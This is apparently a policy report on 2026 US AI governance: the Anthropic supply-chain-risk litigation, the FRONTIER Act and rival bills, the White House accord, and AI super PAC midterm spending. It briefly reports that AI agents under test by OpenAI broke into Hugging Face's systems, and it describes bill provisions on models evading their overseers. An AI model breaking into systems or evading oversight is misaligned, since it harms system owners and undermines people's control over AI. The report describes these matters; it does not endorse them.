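The rulings are compatible in how they interpret the statutes. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode, quotes the appeals judges as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 act concerns what a supplier does, whatever its motives. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority counted that as manipulating the product.

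The judges disagreed more about the danger. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, was concerned with what Anthropic might do during training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his fear that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Training could cause such a failure even if Anthropic could not access the installed model. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Lin found nothing in its records to explain why those tests would miss such a problem.

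Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop hostile or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation as a national security threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the same reading could cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. All three judges were Republican appointees. George H. W. Bush nominated Henderson, and Trump nominated the two in the majority.

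The courts contradicted each other about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Both relied on the fact that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the company had spoken out. The D.C. Circuit inferred that officials did not mind the criticism, while Lin inferred that they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and did not believe it was a saboteur.

Each court's account explains part of what happened. Hegseth had demanded the same clause from all AI suppliers, so a company that refused it quietly would probably have lost its Pentagon contract too. But a disagreement over a clause cannot explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why an army boot supplier could not have used it for bookkeeping. The insults in the two posts suggest that politics and Anthropic's public defiance led to those broader penalties.

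Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the administration urged the court to refuse on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). While the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, noting that in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

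### Procurement, safety and party

The contract dispute was mainly about procurement. A government may choose its suppliers, and Lin repeated that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude. Neither court had to decide whether developers should publish safety plans, test their models for biological weapons risks or submit to audits. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds. Its objection to autonomous weapons concerned model reliability, which is a safety issue, but no state frontier law regulates the military's use of AI.

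Trump and Hegseth ignored these distinctions. In their posts, they told supporters that a company that put limits on its own technology was left-wing, and they tied it to effective altruism. This was a stronger party cue than anything in Trump's first-day revocation of Biden's AI order, because it came from the president and named an enemy. A Republican legislator who introduced a transparency bill after February 2026 had to expect opponents to say that Anthropic wanted it.

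Many conservatives and business groups did not follow the administration's lead. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the designation "plain old bullying". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wanted Congress to override state AI laws, also asked to be heard in the case. Its members sell to the government and had reason to fear similar treatment.

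The Pentagon had conservative defenders too. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end a court's review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. In *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, Foretek (2026) reported that a think tank aligned with Trump asked the D.C. Circuit in November not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models. Sacks had dismissed such warnings as fear-mongering a year earlier.

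### Mythos and the vetting proposal

On April 7, 2026, less than six weeks after Trump's post, Anthropic announced that it would share its new Mythos model with selected organizations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. The fear was that a model good at finding such weaknesses would also help criminals and foreign governments exploit them.

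Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive." According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, and the White House budget office prepared rules to let other agencies use it. By then, Lin's injunction had suspended Trump's order to agencies, but it did not require anyone to work with Anthropic. The designation under the 2018 act still applied to the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency. Officials wanted the model enough to deal with Anthropic even though Trump had promised never to do business with the company again.

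In May the White House went further and considered requiring developers to get clearance before releasing some frontier models. That would have resembled the licensing that critics of effective altruism had attacked in 2023. Supporters of clearance could argue that once a dangerous model was public, officials could not take it back. Opponents feared delay, favoritism and a lead for China. The argument about regulatory capture also applies fully to a system in which a company needs the government's permission to compete.

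In February, White House staff opposed the Utah bill, which mainly required developers to publish safety plans. Three months later, White House officials were discussing a much stricter rule, the clearance system, though Trump settled on voluntary tests of hacking ability in June. Mythos is the most likely reason they considered the stricter rule. Who would be in charge also mattered, since the Utah bill would have given authority to a state and the clearance system would have given it to Trump's own officials.

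### The accord and the new overseer

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trump nonetheless dismissed calls for guardrails in September. Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police" and reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Four days before the signing, the D.C. Circuit had allowed the Pentagon to continue treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

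The accord borrows from American law on public companies' accounts, which also requires internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Executives of public companies who sign false financial statements can face fines or prison, and shareholders can sue. Under the accord, a company that hired a lenient auditor or ignored a critical one would risk only embarrassment. Illinois had made annual audits compulsory for large developers in July, so for companies covered by that law, the accord's provision for an auditor adds little except an earlier start.

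On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton was the director of national intelligence and had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knew about both classified threats and corporate audits. His appointment gave the administration one senior person to hold responsible for AI, but he would have needed an act of Congress to punish a company for breaking the accord.

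### Can danger override party?

The events of 2026 show that new AI capabilities can change what an administration does even after it has labeled the people warning about AI as partisan. The White House used Anthropic's model, tested others like it and asked companies for outside audits. Trump did not first have to admit that Anthropic or Biden had been right. His officials called the subject national security or "super intelligence", which let them act on the danger without adopting their opponents' language.

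The accord is weaker evidence than the vetting discussion. The companies had their own reasons to sign, since a voluntary agreement might make Congress or the states less eager to pass binding rules. Trump signed five weeks before the midterm elections, when many voters were worried about AI. The break-in at Hugging Face may have influenced him, but he would have had an electoral motive without it.

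Voluntary steps also avoid the question of formal regulation, which divided the parties. In 2021, Republican state legislators were nearly as worried about AI as Democrats but much less willing to support regulating it. A Republican president can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose binding rules, as most of his party's legislators did before AI safety was associated with either party. Stronger evidence would be a Republican majority voting for binding rules on AI companies, or Trump signing such rules into law.

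Biden had also begun with voluntary commitments. In July 2023 he announced safety commitments from seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which signed Trump's accord three years later. Biden introduced compulsory reporting about three months after those commitments. By late November 2026, almost two months after the accord, Trump had not done so.

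## The FRONTIER Act and the search for a federal safety law

Congress could have made the promises in Trump's accord binding, and in 2026 members of both parties were drafting bills that would have dealt with many of the same issues. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July, had advanced the furthest. They had agreed on what to require of AI developers and how far to limit state laws. After the November election, Trahan rewrote the limits on state laws, and Obernolte did not immediately accept the change.

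Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already made a bipartisan attempt in September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The two had worked together on licensing two years earlier. Their bill would have created a testing program in the Department of Energy and barred developers from releasing their most advanced models unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It did not become law. Obernolte and Trahan proposed something closer to a trade, in which companies would accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones.

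### The draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members of each party released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft's main safety duties would apply to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers would have to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, defined with SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The plan would have to explain how the company judged that risk, protected its models' weights and responded to incidents. It would also have to cover models used only inside the company, including the danger that one might get around its overseers.

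The draft would have required licensed independent auditors to check every six months whether each company was following its plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies could have been fined up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A violation lasting 30 days could therefore have cost a company up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53. The draft would also have written CAISI into law and given it $300 million over three years, about ten times its existing budget.

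In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used the models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new federal rules. California would also lose a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Unless Congress renewed them, the transparency and audit duties and the limits on states would all expire after three years, so both sides would lose something if they failed to reach a new agreement.

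Safety advocates stood to gain a good deal from the draft. Only Illinois had passed a bill requiring outside audits of frontier developers, and its audits were annual. A federal law would also have bound companies wherever they were based. Yet several leading safety groups opposed the draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Days before the draft came out, ARI began running advertisements in Massachusetts opposing preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but judged it harmful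 on balance because it blocked so many state laws.

Some Republicans also opposed the three-year freeze. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that companies would use it in court to attack state measures. One signer was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose safety bill the White House had opposed in February. A week later he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters may have had other reasons for choosing him, but the White House's opposition to his bill evidently did not keep him from winning.

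### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could have claimed part of it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it into 11 bills by subject. The main safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte argues that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules and keeping the country ahead in AI.

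The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers and adds duties at each one.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
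| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed outside organization assess its precautions at least every six months |

The spending test fixes a weakness in the state laws. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion on its models would have too little revenue to be covered by most of SB 53, but would count as large under the FRONTIER Act. Conversely, a developer that earned $600 million a year and had spent $800 million on AI over three years would have to publish a safety plan in California but not under the federal bill. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models that took less computing power to train.

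For the biggest companies, the bill went further than any state law. Illinois' auditors check whether a company keeps its own promises. The federal assessors would also judge whether its precautions were good enough, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety plans.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. An assessor would have to estimate probabilities that nobody can measure well and decide how to weigh deaths against profits, and the bill doesn't specify how to do either.

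A company that failed its assessment would have to state within 14 days what it planned to do, and publish a redacted copy of the report. It would not be fined for inadequate precautions alone, and it could usually keep releasing models. But if the assessors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first emergency order could last up to 45 days. The secretary could then issue a 90-day order and renew it after making new findings. Violations could bring fines of $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for people who deliberately broke an order.

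Party politics could affect how officials used these powers. The secretary is a political appointee and, under the bill, would appoint the under secretary who licensed the assessors and wrote the rules. A future administration could enforce the statute weakly without changing it. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue companies over the disclosure and audit duties. However, a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold, and a lenient federal settlement might end it.

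### Narrower limits on states, with no end date

Obernolte and Trahan also narrowed the limits on state law. The June draft would have barred states from nearly all regulation of AI development. The July bill blocked "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. California's law on training data would probably have survived.

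The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws were safe. The July bill also dropped the three-year limit. It was clearly better than the June draft for people mainly worried about privacy or children, but less welcome to those who wanted states to keep strengthening their frontier laws, because it would permanently block the central parts of those laws. The bill did not plainly cover a state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which Newsom and Hochul had rejected, but companies would have argued in court that it did.

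The changes won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, had disliked the earlier draft. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, she called the new bill "the strongest AI safety proposal to date" and welcomed its narrower preemption. Trahan's office published praise from nine organizations, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association was not among them.

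### No vote before the election

Over the summer, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and by September 17 none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing on the safety bill in November and said the bills could then be recombined for a floor vote in December.

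The delay had several causes, possibly including partisan opposition. Few large bills pass within two months of their introduction, and the House was about to leave for the campaign. Trahan had also complicated matters in her own party, whose leaders were preparing a separate AI agenda for the midterms. On September 16, a group of 107 Democrats sent Speaker Mike Johnson a letter asking him to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. They wanted action, but because only Democrats signed the letter, it also gave them something to use against Republicans if Johnson refused. Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat who signed it, still said Congress needed to pass Obernolte's legislation. He thought both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits.

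Outside groups split less by party than by the terms they would accept. In a letter dated the same day and published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits, government-set standards and a federal floor that states could exceed. The signers included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which had also fought preemption in 2025.

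### Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act

On November 19, a little over two weeks after Democrats won control of both chambers, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that she now proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal act would remain in force. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that she also wanted broader incident reporting and new rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not released the full text by November 29.

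Deadlines for reporting incidents show what the revision would change. California generally allows developers 15 days, while the federal bill allows 72 hours, so either version would preempt California's deadline. If another state later required reports within 24 hours, the July bill would block its law, but the November revision would allow it. Other comparisons would be harder. If a state law covered more companies than the federal act but imposed smaller fines, a court would have to decide whether it was more protective.

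Also on November 19, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It too would require safety plans and incident reports, and would let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

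Maloy, who represents Utah, argued that companies building the most powerful systems should have to show they had prepared properly, and that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support shows that a Republican in Congress can accept binding safety rules without getting a uniform national standard in exchange. But she was one member, and she was backing an outline, which is a weaker commitment than a bill. Beyer said they were still asking experts for advice on the text.

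| Proposal | State laws that would give way | Lead Republican |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Most laws on developing AI models, for three years | Obernolte |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Rules on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, with no time limit | Obernolte |
| Trahan's revision, November | Only laws less strict than the federal act | None when reported |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | None that give stronger protection | Maloy |

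### The bargain before and after the election

Most Republicans in these talks wanted a single set of rules. If states can always add duties, a company has to follow the strictest state on each subject, and a federal law becomes one more set of rules to obey. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made this case at a panel on December 1. Keith reports that Schruers said the costs fall hardest on smaller businesses, and that the goal is a "harmonized national approach" rather than preemption for its own sake.

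Most Democrats and safety groups wanted a federal minimum. Congress rarely passes major technology laws, while AI changes within months, so a permanent ceiling could leave the country with rules written for the models of 2026. Fiefia, speaking at the same panel, thought even the three-year freeze in the June draft was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI." The July bill would have restricted states indefinitely, though on fewer subjects.

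The positions are fairly close. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them. A federal floor and a federal ceiling would then have the same effect at first, since no existing state law would be stricter than the federal one. The dispute would be only about future state laws. Congress could compromise by blocking new state rules for a limited time, or only while the federal assessments were actually being carried out.

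In June, Republicans controlled the House, so a Democrat who wanted a safety bill to move had to offer them something, and Trahan offered preemption. After the election, with Democrats due to take over the committees and the floor in January, she no longer needed to offer it to get a hearing or a vote. A bill would still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump's signature, so the election did not reduce Republicans' power over what happened after a House vote.

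At the start of December, the House still had not passed the FRONTIER Act. Bills expire when a Congress ends in early January, so unless members acted within weeks, Trahan or someone else would have to reintroduce it. Waiting favored Democrats who wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Republicans who wanted uniform rules had more reason to settle while they still controlled the House, but a December bill would have needed some Democratic votes in the Senate, and those Democrats could expect better terms a month later.

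### The caucus and the select committee

On the day Trahan and the SAFE AI sponsors published their outlines, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its members plan to promote bipartisan bills and to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief Congress after a serious incident. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the 26 founding members and calls that notable given the White House's opposition to regulation.

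A caucus can help Republicans interested in safety work on the subject together without endorsing a Democratic bill, but it cannot hold official hearings, issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. Seven members is also a small start for a party that held about half the House.

A select committee, set up by the House for one subject, could investigate companies and pull together work that was spread across eight committees in 2026, although such committees often cannot approve legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their own authority, Semafor reported. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of the House and Senate, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position. This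 dispute among Democrats could delay a safety bill even if Republicans did not obstruct it.

Democrats also disagreed about how strict the law should be. In September, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence permanently. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House version would also pause the development of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could face 20 years in prison.

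On November 30, Dario Amodei took a position between Casar's ban and the FRONTIER Act. He proposed independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic, his company, had opposed licensing in 2023, and he was now asking for something close to it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. A bill strict enough to satisfy Casar would be unlikely to win Obernolte's support.

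### The president's veto

Trump had asked Congress for a single national standard, so he had some reason to sign a law like the July bill. Trahan's revision would impose federal duties on companies without the uniformity he wanted. Such a floor would make the bill more attractive to Democrats but make Trump less likely to sign it. He would also be unlikely to support Amodei's plan, because in June he had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

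In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that supporters could find 60 Senate votes for an AI bill but would struggle to override a veto. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Even if all seven Republicans in the new caucus kept their seats and voted to override, supporters could still be 24 votes short in the House.

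In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Wiblin suggests that Congress start with narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, which might win enough Republican votes to override a veto. Whistleblower protections and incident reports to Congress might also win enough votes, but he is less sure of them. Supporters could also attach safety rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defense bill, as Republican leaders considered doing with preemption in 2025.

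## AI money and the 2026 midterm elections

While members of Congress argued over the FRONTIER Act, people in the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Their money went to two rival networks of super PACs, each of which supported candidates of both parties. Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and most of the Republicans whom the pro-safety network supported lost.

### The networks and their donors

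Leading the Future, the political network that attacked Alex Bores over the RAISE Act, launched in August 2025. Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had opposed candidates who wanted stricter rules and supported friendly ones in both parties. Gage lists its main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. The network wants one federal law to replace state AI laws.

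It has a committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) also describes a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

Brad Carson, a Democrat from Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the rival network, Public First. Its Jobs and Democracy committee supports Democrats, and its Defending Our Values committee supports Republicans. The network's nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Carson and Stewart want binding rules for frontier developers. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide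 Them?* notes that Public First also defends state AI laws, which could put it at odds with the FRONTIER Act.

The networks' choices among Republicans fit these aims. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte, whose bill would limit state laws. Public First spent more than $950,000 on Celeste Maloy's primary, and she later proposed a federal law that would leave stricter state laws in place.

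The Los Angeles Times (2026) found that both networks' advertisements mostly avoided mentioning AI. One for Maloy quoted Donald Trump's praise of her. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected that the real reason for the spending was that Stewart had previously held her seat, but Public First said it chose her because she had worked on AI regulation. In Texas, AI-linked super PACs with similarly bland names had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates by April, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

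Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, took a populist approach and focused on defeating candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes Guardrails Alliance as a super PAC that Democratic organizers founded with tech workers' support. Teachers' and professors' unions also funded it. Tomorrow Together's leaders included Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

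Public First and the populists had opposite views of partisan coding, though campaign finance trackers put both in the "pro-safety" category. Carson and Stewart wanted to keep AI safety bipartisan, while the populists, according to Gage, wanted Democrats to become the party that stands up to AI money.

### How much they spent

The published totals differ widely because they cover different groups and different kinds of spending.

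| Measure | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Independent spending on federal races, as of November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

The middle row comes from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker uses Federal Election Commission filings, including those for independent expenditures, which are payments to urge a federal candidate's election or defeat without coordinating with a campaign. The totals cover every AI-focused super PAC on each side, so the $44.4 million includes the populists and other allies of Public First.

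The bottom row, from NDTV Profit (2026), covers only the two main networks. Public First supplied its own figure. Both networks probably counted spending other than independent expenditures, such as issue advertisements by their nonprofits. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Federal candidate filings do not include that spending because they do not cover state races.

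Late spending explains some of the rest. On November 6, the tracker showed that Leading the Future's network had spent $3.2 million on Senate candidate Darline Graham of South Carolina, while news reports put the figure between $4.1 million and $4.8 million. The committees' final reports on the election were not due until December 3.

These items account for only a few million dollars of Leading the Future's gap of at least $26 million. Public First's gap is at least $19 million, and excluding its allies from the tracker's total makes it larger. Outsiders cannot check most of the difference without itemized figures for the nonprofits. It is also unclear what the $125 million includes, because Leading the Future's main committee reported receiving only $50.3 million directly in 2025. The rest may have gone to other parts of the network or consisted of pledges.

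By either count, the safety side spent more than its opponents, although it had raised less. Both sides spent little compared with the election as a whole. CBS News' *Conservative donors injected record cash into the midterms. It didn't pay off* (2026) cites an estimate of $11.87 billion for federal races alone. The two networks' own totals come to about 1 percent of that. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

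### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks fought each other directly in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026, would in effect choose its next representative. Weigel wrote that Bores was far behind the leading candidates when Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025, and that the attack helped him get noticed.

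An early advertisement against Bores argued that laws like his RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU (2026). Later advertisements attacked his character and linked him to Sam Bankman-Fried. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores's first campaign for the state Assembly in 2022. This gave the alleged link more basis than Popular Information had recognized when it called an earlier version of the claim inaccurate.

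Public First's advertisements praised Bores for writing the RAISE Act. He also had help from Dream NYC, a super PAC whose two largest backers were safety-minded employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in June, Public First and Leading the Future had each spent just over $7.5 million on the race. By the end, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million and Public First $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts spending for Bores at $19 million because she counts all the pro-safety groups.

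Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores's side had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor for whom Lasher once worked, had put $10 million behind Lasher. With Leading the Future's $8 million, that made $18 million, so outside money was roughly even between the two leading candidates.

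The result was not a vote against AI safety rules, because the district would send a supporter of AI regulation to Congress whichever of the two candidates won. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

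Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs Chamber of Progress, a left-leaning technology trade group, thought both networks meant the $27 million in spending as a signal to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future was showing legislators what might happen if they regulated AI without the industry's input, while Public First was showing them that they could count on help if they did.

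Each side could claim some success. Bores lost, and other legislators would notice. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, argued that a backlash against Leading the Future had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls before the attacks to within a few thousand votes of winning. The $19 million that safety groups spent on Bores explains this rise at least as well. In an article on Encode AI's website, Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money the safety side could raise.

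The actions of Leading the Future's donors are better evidence that the fight hurt the group. After the primary, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million under heavy pressure from OpenAI employees. In October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again.

Public First had a clearer success in North Carolina, where it spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in her March primary. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that she led by little more than 1,000 votes and that the money had likely helped her. With a margin that small, the spending could well have decided the race. The result kept a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission in office, but it did not affect the party balance because her challenger was a progressive Democrat.

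### What the networks won in November

Both networks spent most of their money in the primaries. HR NEWS cites an Intercept analysis that put their primary spending at $50.7 million and found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The public's growing dislike of data centers had made AI money awkward for candidates in close races.

Leading the Future had a better overall record than Public First. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still uncalled. One was the U.S. Senate race in Mississippi, which the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith, later lost, according to a headline in Fortune (2026). Leading the Future's win rate was therefore 85 or 88 percent, depending on the other uncalled race. Public First won with 10 of its 17 congressional candidates, or 59 percent.

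These rates mostly reflect which seats the networks chose. Leading the Future supported many candidates who were almost certain to win, and some had little record on AI. According to Gage, it lost all three competitive general-election races it entered: Graham's in South Carolina, and House races in Montana and North Carolina. Its defenders could reply that winning close races was never the main purpose. A member who owes it a favor may help block or soften a bill, and blocking legislation takes fewer allies than passing it.

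Public First took more risks, and its results split by party. Gage names nine of its general-election candidates. All four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Only one of the five Republicans won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

The populists appeared to do best. By Gage's count, all 11 candidates targeted by Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance lost, but this counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because he is on both lists. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Think Big had endorsed but not spent money on. The national swing to Democrats cannot explain his loss, though that does not prove that Guardrails Alliance caused it.

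### How bipartisan money can produce a partisan result

On Gage's list, Public First started with four Democratic and five Republican candidates and ended with four Democrats and one Republican. The Democratic share rose from 44 to 80 percent, although no politician changed position and no donor favored Democrats.

This could make AI safety look more like a Democratic cause in the new Congress. A Republican who wants to write a safety bill will have fewer colleagues to recruit than if the other four had won. Most of the newcomers who campaigned on AI rules will be Democrats, and reporters will quote them. Donors may also decide that supporting pro-safety Republicans wastes money, which would leave even fewer of them in Congress after 2028.

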